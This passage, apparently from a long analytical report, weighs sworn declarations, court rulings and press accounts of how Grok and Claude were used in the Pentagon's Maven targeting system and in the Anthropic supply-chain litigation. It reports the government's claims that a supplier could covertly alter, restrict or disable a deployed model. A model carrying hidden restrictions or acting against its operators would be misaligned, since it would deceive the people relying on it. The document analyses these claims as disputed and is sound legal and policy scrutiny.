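In paragraph 10, Stanley predicted that the "many tools" that rely on the Grok Gov Model would be "severely impacted" if limits on energy or reserve computing power prevented the department from deploying, refining and upgrading it. In a further passage that C4ISRNET quotes, he argued that if xAI could not keep improving Grok, the department's ability to "keep pace with adversaries will be impaired". Most of the harm he described would come from losing future versions of the model. In the published quotations, he did not say that Maven's copy of Grok was in Southaven or predict that it would stop working if the turbines did.

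xAI made a bolder claim in October, in a brief to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), from a site that follows lawsuits over AI, quotes the company as arguing that under an injunction "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". xAI added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If that is right, a shutdown would hurt more than one of the military's possible suppliers. The government would have more at stake, but less of it would depend on anything special about Grok.

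The lawyers did not quote the declaration's most useful sentence about targeting. According to C4ISRNET, Stanley wrote that Grok "is deployed in Maven Smart Systems (MSS)" to support missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Stanley states directly, in the present tense, that a language model from xAI supports targeting, but the statement is very broad. Targeting covers all six phases of the cycle, and the same list includes recruitment. In the invented case of the cold store, Grok would be supporting targeting if it summarised the forty reports, ranked the building against other nominations, or corrected the grammar in the commander's brief. C4ISRNET notes that Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used Grok in combat.

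### What "enabled" the strikes

AFP and the Justice Department quote the same sentence from paragraph 6 of the declaration but give it different subjects. AFP, in a report carried by Terra Daily, wrote that Maven Smart Systems "enabled" the strikes, while the Justice Department wrote in its memorandum that Grok enabled them "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems".

In the memorandum, the quotation marks open at "enabled", so the verb and what follows are Stanley's words, while "Grok" and the bracketed phrase about Maven are the lawyers'. AFP also put the subject outside the quotation marks, but its version fits the rest of the sentence more easily. If Stanley wrote that Maven enabled the strikes and then called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible, every quoted word fits, and lawyers who wanted to begin the sentence with Grok would have had to move Maven into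 a bracket, as they did. Control Plane's *The Pentagon Used xAI’s Grok to Help Bomb Iran* (2026), a newsletter on AI security, reads the sentence the same way and describes Grok as part of a system that enabled the strikes.

Maven is the headquarters' main software, so saying that it enabled 2,000 strikes is close to saying that the software was running. Grok, the language model, is only one layer of Maven, and saying that it enabled the strikes credits one component with the output of the whole system.

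Headline writers then replaced the verb with "direct" in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* and with "fire" in Sunil's (2026) *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*.

| Account | Who or what acted | The action |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Daily (AFP), June | Maven Smart Systems | "enabled" US forces to deploy the munitions |
| U.S. Department of Justice, June | Grok, "through" Maven | "enabled" US forces to deploy them |
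| C4ISRNET, June | US forces | used Grok "to help deploy" them |
| eWeek, June | Grok | "helped direct" 2,000 strikes |
| Iran Herald (RT), June | Grok | "helped fire" 2,000 missiles |
| Ynet, June | The Pentagon | used Grok "to fire" thousands of missiles |
| Bot Mutiny, quoting xAI's brief, October | The American military | "relies on Grok for targeting operations" |

Directing and firing are part of aiming, the one role that no one has attributed to Grok under penalty of perjury. "Missiles" is an embellishment too, since Stanley wrote "munitions", which also covers bombs. Ynet adds that Stanley "testified" in a Mississippi court, which could suggest that he took the witness stand, when in fact he submitted a document.

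Smaller errors spread in the same way. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* and Tom's Hardware both report that Grok is one of four models supporting mission-critical operations on classified networks. The memorandum gives four as the number for national security applications in general and three as the number for classified networks. Tom's Hardware credits Wired for its account, so the two outlets may share a source, and their agreement doesn't make the number more likely to be right. According to Bot Mutiny, Mississippi Today attributed the phrase "provides critical support" to Stanley, but in the memorandum those words are the lawyers' summary of his declaration.

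The government's language also grew stronger between June and October. In June its lawyers wrote of "artificial-intelligence innovation that supports" the department's military operations. In the complaint they filed on 23 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), this became "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" those operations. For the strikes themselves, the lawyers cited the same declaration as before and again made Grok the subject of "enabled".

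xAI's brief of 12 October is the clearest example of a claim gaining strength without new evidence. Stanley had listed targeting among the missions that Grok supports in Maven. The company told the appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict, which it did not name. It cited declarations from the district court for this, so the brief adds no second witness. xAI probably does know things about Grok's military use that it has not disclosed, but the brief was advocacy, by a company that expected an injunction to cost it billions of dollars.

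### The numbers

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of one every 173 seconds. A person or a machine could have spent much longer than that on each target, because targets can be handled in parallel. Fifty teams working at once could each spend almost two and a half hours per target and still get through 2,000 in 96 hours. Determining whether that rate is alarming would require logs of how many people reviewed the targets, and when.

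The count of targets is also imprecise. Slightly more than 2,000 munitions for 2,000 targets is barely more than one weapon per target on average. That may be right for a campaign against launchers, radars and single buildings, but large sites usually take several weapons, so the staff may have counted separate points within one base as separate targets. A yard with two missile trucks, for example, could be one target or two. The figure also covers weapons that US forces "deployed", so it doesn't show how many hit, or how many of the places were what the folders described.

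Stanley's claim that Grok greatly increased efficiency needs a comparison, and the published quotations don't include one. He would have to estimate how many targets the same staff could have struck in 96 hours with Maven but without Grok, or with another language model in its place. The total of 2,000 targets doesn't show how much Grok contributed. It could have added 1,500 targets if the staff would otherwise have struck 500, or only 100 if they would have struck 1,900, which would be a much smaller gain than the headlines suggest.

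Stanley also stated in the declaration, according to C4ISRNET, that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Stanley equated the daily total to 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages, which works out to 250 words a page.

The number of tokens a model processes reveals little about targeting, as the forty reports on the cold store show. At 500 words each, they would total 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens. If ten officers each asked for a summary, the model would process about 270,000 tokens for one building. A recruiter who pasted in a stack of personnel files could use as many tokens for work unrelated to targeting. Dividing four days of the model's traffic by 2,000 targets gives about 12,000 pages per target, which is implausibly high and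 suggests that most of the text had nothing to do with those strikes.

Two billion tokens a day, divided among the 50,000 to 100,000 users that Harper reported in 2026, is about 20,000 to 40,000 tokens per user, or 60 to 120 pages. The true figure for people on the top-secret network must be higher, because not all users work there. Still, this looks like heavy office use. Stanley attributed the tokens to Maven's users and did not say, in the quoted sentence, that Grok processed all of them. The number is good evidence that people use language models heavily in Maven, but hardly of anything more specific.

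### When Grok entered Maven

Grok could not have helped with a strike before it was available on the network where staff planned that strike. The start of the 96 hours and the day Maven's users could first use Grok would show whether Grok was available in time, but neither date is public.

In the sentence AFP quotes, Stanley places the strikes "within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury", which could mean any four days of the campaign. C4ISRNET places them in "the first four days" of combat. That is plausible, since air campaigns often open with their heaviest attacks, on targets that staff have prepared in advance.

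Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, while Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini were available on unclassified ones. Four days later, and days before the war began, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that a defence official had confirmed xAI had signed an agreement to use Grok on classified systems. Officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and Axios could not establish how long it would take.

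After an agreement permits a supplier to install a model, engineers still have to put it on a closed network and security staff have to approve it. In this case, Palantir would also have had to connect it to Maven's tools. Some of that work may have begun before the agreement was signed, but finishing it within a few days of the signing would be fast.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the Justice Department's version comes from mid-March. Claw Times, relaying a TechCrunch report of 16 March, quotes Pentagon statements that Grok had been "onboarded" to classified infrastructure but was "not yet being used" in a classified setting. This account is second-hand, and an official who answers a reporter may not know what every command is doing. AFP also reports that the government had to acknowledge in March that it was still using Claude for the war.

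Later reports are consistent with a slow transition. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes the announcement and describes it as a plan to integrate the companies' models into classified networks. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June, a week before Stanley signed, that the department was still testing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements. Grok could have been running in Maven for some units while other parts of the department were still testing it.

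If Stanley's present tense is accurate, Grok was in Maven by 15 June. Vincent reported in September that Emil Michael had said the move off Claude happened "months ago". Michael gave no exact date, but his remark is consistent with a change in spring or early summer. His complaint about relying on a single model also suggests that for a time there was no second model to fall back on.

If the 96 hours were the first four days of the strikes and the March statements were correct, Grok was not doing classified work during those strikes, and the language model in Maven was presumably Claude. The lawyers' statement that Grok enabled the strikes would then be false. Stanley's statement might be true if read very literally, provided he wrote that Maven enabled the strikes and meant to praise what Grok had since added to Maven, but it would still mislead almost everyone who read it.

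One innocent explanation is that the 96 hours came later in the campaign, after Grok had arrived. Another is that one command had early access that the official who spoke in March did not know about. The present evidence suggests that Grok was first used in Maven between 23 February and 15 June, more likely after mid-March than before. That range is too wide to connect Grok with any particular strike or to rule out a connection.

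### The case for believing Stanley

Stanley is well placed to know whether Grok is in Maven because he runs the Pentagon's office for data and AI. His staff can presumably see which models the platform calls and how many tokens they process, a count that software typically records automatically. He is a weaker witness on the 2,000 targets because that figure would have come to him from the operational commands.

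A false statement that Grok was deployed in Maven would also have been reckless. Tens of thousands of people use the platform, and those with access to its language tools could have noticed that Grok was missing. Most could not have said so publicly, but they could have told an inspector general or a member of Congress. Michael's remarks in September support Stanley on this point, though the two men work for the same department and may have relied on the same information.

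The disclosure was also politically damaging. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats had demanded details of AI's role in selecting targets and asked whether it had helped pick an Iranian school that US forces bombed on the first day of the war. Three months later the Pentagon's AI chief volunteered that a chatbot company's model was supporting targeting. Ynet calls this the first explicit acknowledgement by a senior American official that the military had used such a model in strikes on Iran, although AFP's account of the March admission about Claude makes it doubtful that this was the first. Democratic senators were soon preparing bills to restrict military AI.

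How much extra trust Stanley's statement deserves depends on whether he saw it as a damaging admission. Words like "testament" and "greatly increased" suggest pride. He was also helping a supplier that the department wanted to keep when it had fallen out with another. Critics of military AI could use the fact that Grok works inside the targeting software against the Pentagon, so the statement deserves extra trust on that point, but not in its praise of Grok's effect on the campaign.

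His forecast of harm is more plausible than it may first appear. Two other models were suitable for classified work, but the Pentagon had just discovered with Claude how hard it is to remove a model from systems people use every day. Losing a second supplier in the same year would have been a serious nuisance, even with substitutes available. Whether turning off turbines in Mississippi would have caused that loss depends on where the Grok Gov Model runs, how much spare capacity xAI has elsewhere and how quickly it could obtain permitted power.

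### What the court has examined

The government submitted Stanley's account but argued in the same filing that the judge should not assess it. The lawyers wrote that the government's reasons for opposing the suit "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case". They argued that the rules of procedure gave the United States an absolute right to end the case because xAI had not yet filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment. They quoted a footnote in the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources*, which states that a district court has "no adjudicatory role" when a party is entitled to dismissal. They also cited *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that decisions not to enforce a law are generally unsuitable for judicial review.

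If that argument had succeeded, the case would have ended without anyone questioning Stanley. Under the government's theory, his declaration was background, and the outcome would have been the same whatever use of Grok he had described.

The plaintiffs also had little reason to fight over Maven, and no means of doing so. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the groups that represent the NAACP, told C4ISRNET, "This isn't about national security." The NAACP's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) accused the government of arguing that xAI may break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". Both statements object to the government's power and motives without contesting Stanley's facts. This is not ordinarily a concession, because lawyers rarely spend effort on facts they think are irrelevant.

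According to xAI's October brief, the judge said the court intended to deny the government's motion to intervene but issued no written order. With a hearing on the injunction approaching, the government appealed what it called a "constructive denial" and asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case during the appeal.

Later that month, the court allowed the government to join the case as a plaintiff but refused to let it end the suit, as *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported on 21 October. Two days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, describes it as a request for a ruling that the government can end the lawsuit. The department's lawyers repeated the figure of 2,000 targets in this complaint.

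On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her findings that the plaintiffs have standing under the Clean Air Act, that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and that the provision for citizen suits does not violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. The NAACP's side welcomed the ruling, saying that the courts have "repeatedly rejected attempts by xAI and the DOJ" (quoted in Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

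Brown could decide all of those questions without knowing what Grok did in Iran. But to rule on the request for an injunction, a judge has to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest, as the Supreme Court did in the case over the Navy's sonar. Stanley's forecast would count as evidence there, and the NAACP's lawyers could ask to question him about it. Their most useful questions would be about electricity and reserve computing power, and they would have much less reason to ask which week Grok entered Maven or what it did with a target there.

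## Claude's military role in Anthropic's lawsuits

The plaintiffs in Mississippi knew nothing about Maven, so they could not contradict Stanley. The Pentagon faced a better-informed opponent in March 2026, when Anthropic sued it in two courts. Both sides filed sworn statements and had good reason to attack each other's. One court ruled for Anthropic and the other for the government. The court record is probably the best-tested public evidence on the American military's use of a language model. It covers who controlled Claude much more fully than what Claude did, because control was the central issue in the lawsuits.

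### Two limits and two statutes

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the final ruling by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, attacks in which no person makes the decision). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data.

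On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to comply. Hegseth announced the designation that day. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, an order that the government later conceded had no basis in statute.

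The Pentagon relied on two laws. The law at issue in the case before Lin, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires any challenge to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

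Neither of the company's two limits rules out much of the targeting cycle. In the invented strike on the cold store, Claude could have summarised the forty reports and ranked the building against other nominations without breaching either limit, as long as an officer decided on the strike. By January 2026 the military's version of the usage policy expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Lin's order records no allegation that the military had crossed either limit. The argument over autonomous weapons was about what the Pentagon might want to do later, so it is not evidence that Claude ever controlled a weapon.

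### Where Claude ran and who could see it

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to Lin's preliminary order of March (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a government-only model, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also sold products containing Claude to the government.

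Anthropic wrote in its complaint that the department had previously agreed to the two conditions it now rejected. The company supported its case with several declarations, listed by name in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights lawsuits. The most important witness on military use is Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

Ramasamy described how a model reaches a military system. Anthropic gives it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. If the Pentagon approves the model, it runs as a fixed copy. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the copy or switch it off. To alter anything, the company has to train a new model, which must pass the tests before it replaces the old one.

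This account helped Anthropic's case, so on its own it would deserve some caution. But the Pentagon was eager to show the opposite, and it had its own engineers, contractors and servers to draw on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a 2 March memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the government's brief of that day also warned about the company's access to the department's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure".

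In his second declaration, on 24 March, four days after Anthropic's reply was due, Michael no longer claimed that the company could interfere with a model already in use. He wrote instead about the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern", which she treated as a concession. Anthropic gave the other court the same account in April. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported that the company denied having any "kill switch". This denial is self-serving, but it is far more believable because the government had every means of refuting it and stopped trying.

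Another of Michael's charges became narrower when he had to explain it under oath. His memorandum accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In the declaration of 24 March, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Expecting a call before the military breaks a contract term does give a supplier some influence over operations, and the Pentagon could reasonably dislike that, but it is much less than a role in approving operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

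"Undisputed" has a limited meaning here, because Lin decided the case on written submissions and neither she nor an independent expert inspected a server. Ramasamy also knew less about the Pentagon's tests than about Anthropic's software, because Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The government nevertheless relied on his description of them in its own argument.

| Claim | How it stood in Lin's order and at the July hearing |
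|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 | Undisputed |
| Anthropic can watch, alter or switch off a deployed model | The Pentagon alleged interference in March, then conceded the point |
| A future Claude model could contain hidden restrictions or flaws | Disputed, and the Pentagon's main technical argument by the summer |
| An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation | Anthropic did not contest that someone asked; the government withheld the details |
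| Agencies expanded their use of Claude after the designation | The government did not answer |
| Claude summarised, ranked or proposed targets | Neither side addressed it |

The Pentagon filed its entire administrative record, the documents behind its decision, on the public docket. Claude's part in targeting is therefore missing from the record because officials never included it, not because a judge sealed it.

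Anthropic would be a poor witness about a strike because it cannot see how the military uses its model. An executive's statement that Claude had or had not picked out the cold store would be hearsay at best. The company's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Lin in July that Anthropic had only second-hand information even about agencies' progress in removing Claude.

Better evidence should exist in records that are not public. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score and stores it where Anthropic cannot read it. Records of the Pentagon's tests before deployment would also help, because Lin found that the tests included the scenarios for which the department intended to use the models. If those scenarios included ranking buildings for attack, someone expected Claude to do that. The test records could not show what an officer typed on a particular night, and the risk scores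 alone would reveal little about it, but together they would narrow the possibilities more than anything now public.

### The operation that nobody named

The most informative official sentence about Claude's use comes near the end of Michael's memorandum, where he complained that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems". He added that the company's existing terms clearly permitted that use.

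Michael's statement places Claude inside warfighting systems while they were in use, which the Pentagon did not need to disclose to end a contract. He had a motive to stress how deeply Claude was embedded in those systems, since a deeply embedded supplier looks more dangerous. But he mentioned Claude's presence as background to a complaint about something else, and people are usually less likely to exaggerate background details. "Warfighting systems" is a broad term that would cover the Maven Smart System, but also a great deal of software that has no role in targeting.

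Michael heard about the rest of the incident indirectly. In his first declaration, he said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Someone at the company apparently then told the department. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer, James Harlow, what the question had been. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account for the legal publication Lawfare, Harlow replied that the details were "not suitable" for the public record. He did say that the executive had doubted whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in an ongoing operation.

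Lin asked whether the executive might merely have wondered if Claude was a good choice for the job. Harlow said the record ruled this out. Lin disagreed, and wrote in her order that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability, the law, morality or something else. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection.

The incident also fits Ramasamy's account, because an executive who could read the military's prompts would have had less reason to ask a contractor what was happening.

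Anonymous sources have told reporters that the military used Claude in the raid in Venezuela in January 2026, when US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro. The record makes these reports more plausible but doesn't confirm them. The timing of Michael's complaint is consistent with the raid, and Mongan referred at the hearing to a "foreign situation". But no official named Venezuela in the order or at the hearing, and Harlow described the operation as "ongoing", which is a slightly odd way to describe a single raid.

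It offers even less support for the reports about Iran. According to Mongan, Anthropic gave its assurance to Hegseth in person, which suggests it did so at the meeting on 24 February, days before the campaign against Iran began. The executive's question must therefore have concerned an earlier operation.

In March the government acknowledged that it was still using Claude for the war, AFP reported. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which the court wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The judges wrote this as background to a ruling on another question, and "in connection with" could mean almost anything from planning a strike to translating a supply contract.

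For Claude's particular tasks, readers depend on the press and Anthropic. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, supports parts of the Wall Street Journal's list of uses. It gives intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as examples of what the Pentagon and other agencies did with Claude. Amodei made the statement under his own name, and officials who knew how Claude was used could have contradicted him. But the statement appeared before the war, so it cannot show what anyone did in Iran. The newspaper's sources may also have read it, so the two accounts may not be independent.

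Target identification, the most important item on the list here, has no such support. Claude may well have been used for it, since Claude was connected to Maven and no competing model was on the classified systems shortly before the war. But the government has admitted, in the terms of the Nicaragua judgment, only that Claude was involved in some way in military operations. The rest comes from anonymous sources.

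### What the judges decided

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the statute. Congress had written section 3252 for covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The official who assessed the risk was the wrong one under the department's regulations, and was negotiating with Anthropic at the same time. She found no evidence that Hegseth had seriously considered any milder measure.

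Nearly all of this concerns motive or procedure. Lin's factual findings about military use cover Anthropic's lack of access, the fixed copies, the tests, and the absence of any recorded concern about the company before March. She needed these facts to judge whether the Pentagon could really have feared sabotage. She made no finding on whether Claude had ever read a report about a missile launcher, because her judgment did not depend on it.

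Lin drew some of her strongest evidence against the government from its own conduct. On 4 March, one day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin thought that officials who truly feared a saboteur would have done neither. She repeatedly acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

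The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a 2–1 decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which found "ample support" for the department's view that the "continued integration of Claude" into its information systems was a national security risk. That wording implies that Claude was part of those systems, which nobody disputed, but does not show what Claude did there. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

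The two courts applied different statutes and trusted the Pentagon to different degrees. Lin wanted an articulable reason to expect sabotage and found none, while the majority in Washington was willing to defer to the department's prediction. The same panel had shown similar deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation and contrasted limited financial harm to one company with judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The majority's ruling is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything, and Lin's ruling is also weak evidence about Claude's value in war.

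On 12 May, six days after filing its brief and a week before oral argument, the government sent the D.C. Circuit a letter updating statements in that brief and in a declaration. The docket entry does not identify the statements. Such letters sometimes concern trivial matters, but anyone quoting the Pentagon's evidence in this case should check this one first.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was before the Ninth Circuit in October. Lin's order set aside the designation under section 3252, but the September ruling leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Claude under the 2018 Act.

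### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon has given several deadlines for removing Claude but no date for completing its removal from Maven. Trump's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. At the July hearing, Harlow said the process was continuing and would finish by 30 September.

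The delay of about a month suggests that Claude was somewhat harder to remove than Hegseth had assumed. The lawsuit may also have slowed the work, since Lin had suspended the designation in March. But her injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, so the lawsuit doesn't fully explain the delay.

Harlow's statement is compatible with Michael's remark in September that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". Maven could have changed models in the spring while other offices kept Claude until the autumn. If so, the department's overall deadline is weak evidence of which model an analyst on the targeting staff had in April.

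Lin also asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude since the designation. Harlow objected that the answer would involve confidential information about national security tools and said he was not authorised to respond. Mongan agreed that the subject was sensitive and suggested a private session with the judge. Neither side wanted to discuss it in open court. Anthropic's reluctance was partly due to its wish to keep good relations with the government as a customer.

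In October the Pentagon stated that it had stopped using Claude, but the BBC's sources contradicted this. Palantir's Shyam Sankar supported the Pentagon's account that month, saying that Claude had already been replaced. Palantir runs Maven, so he is well placed to know about that system, but he had an obvious interest in assuring Palantir's largest customers that their software no longer depended on a banned supplier. He is a weaker authority on software that other companies run.

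Both versions could be partly true, depending on what counts as using Claude. Lin found that contractors supply some products that contain Claude and others that they built with its help. An office could delete every Claude account and still run a contractor's program that calls the model in the background. Lin also cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, another Anthropic model. Officials could therefore honestly disagree about whether the department had stopped, depending on whether they counted only Claude Gov in Maven or every Anthropic model. A dated list of systems and the models they called would settle most of the disagreement.

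### The department's accounts of Claude and Grok

The Pentagon wanted to get rid of Anthropic and protect xAI, and its descriptions of Claude and Grok suited those aims. According to an undisputed declaration by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting on 24 February but said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". In June, Stanley wrote that only three models were suitable for the department's most sensitive networks, and that Grok had features no other model could offer. In September, Michael said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

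All three statements can be literally true, since other suppliers existed in February but their models were not yet running on the classified systems. Hegseth was bargaining, though, and a buyer in a negotiation has a reason to claim plenty of alternatives. Michael's remark deserves the most weight because it admits that the department had made itself very vulnerable, although he could also use it to justify the break with Anthropic.

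The Pentagon's actions suggest that it can replace a model, though with some difficulty. In March, during a war, it ordered staff to remove a model that had recently been the only one on its classified networks. That order is hard to reconcile with Stanley's forecast of severe disruption if an electricity shortage held back one of three, although an injunction might take effect with much less notice. However, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the department could not easily do without Claude.

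The two accounts agree that the department needs model updates but draw opposite conclusions from that. Harlow told Lin that the department needs the latest models, and that every new version gives the supplier another opportunity to add a hidden restriction. Stanley told the court in Mississippi that the department would fall behind its adversaries if xAI could not keep improving Grok. Because the department acknowledged its dependence on new versions in both cases, despite having opposite interests in them, that point is more credible than anything it said about how replaceable either model is.

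The danger Harlow described comes from AI models being opaque and their makers having privileged access to them. Mongan answered that this is true of every leading AI company, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model. By that reasoning Grok carries the same technical risk, yet the published quotations from Stanley's declaration do not mention it. The remaining difference was trust, which depends on the department's relations with a company and is weak evidence about its software.

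Ramasamy's evidence is also relevant to xAI's claim that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if a court shut down the turbines. A deployed copy of Claude runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, so a power cut at one of Anthropic's own data centres should not stop it. If the military's copy of Grok runs the same way, losing Southaven would delay the next version but leave the current one working. But xAI may host its government model differently.

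## What armed forces say about AI outside court

Officials discuss AI more freely at briefings, in interviews and at trade conferences than they do in court. They aren't trying to win a lawsuit there, and an official who wants to impress an audience may describe the software in more detail than a lawyer would allow. But they are not under oath, and a reporter who gets a vague answer cannot order them to give a better one.

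### The strikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in response to the killing of three US service members in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition models from Project Maven had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). Bloomberg called this the strongest known confirmation that US forces had used such models to find targets that they then hit.

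According to Moore, Central Command had tried the models in exercises for a year and began using them in operations after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. She said the models had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. The command used Maven's AI to find possible targets, she said, but not to verify them or deploy weapons against them, so her account excludes aiming. Searching images for launchers for an analyst to review counts as intelligence summarisation, although "narrowing down" a list of targets comes close to decision support.

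Moore said that in exercises in late 2023, an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of people when it proposed the order of attack or the best weapon. This is probably the most reliable statement in the interview, because she otherwise spoke well of the technology. Her assurance that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off" is much weaker, because people don't notice the less obvious errors. For example, if a model labelled two long fish lorries outside the cold store as missile trucks, the label would look sensible.

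Everything Moore said could be accurate whether the models found most of the targets or only pointed to places that analysts had watched for years. The link between computer vision and the 85 strikes is also weaker than it appears, because it comes from Bloomberg's paraphrase. In the words Bloomberg quotes, she said that the command had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

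Two years later, for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), reporters asked Central Command whether AI had contributed to one of the strikes, which had killed a student. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, treats the two answers as contradictory. Both could be true if nobody recorded which detections came from a model, because investigators would then find no indication of AI whether or not anyone had used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

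The quoted answer concerned one strike and one list, and someone else in the command may hold better records, so it doesn't support Airwars's further reading that the military cannot tell for any strike whether AI was used. The reply is still informative because it embarrasses a command whose technology chief had promised that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end", though pleading ignorance also spared the command from confirming AI's part in a civilian's death. Tracing AI's role may have become easier since then. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI, but the disclosure may not carry over when an analyst copies the product into a target folder.

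### Statements during the war with Iran

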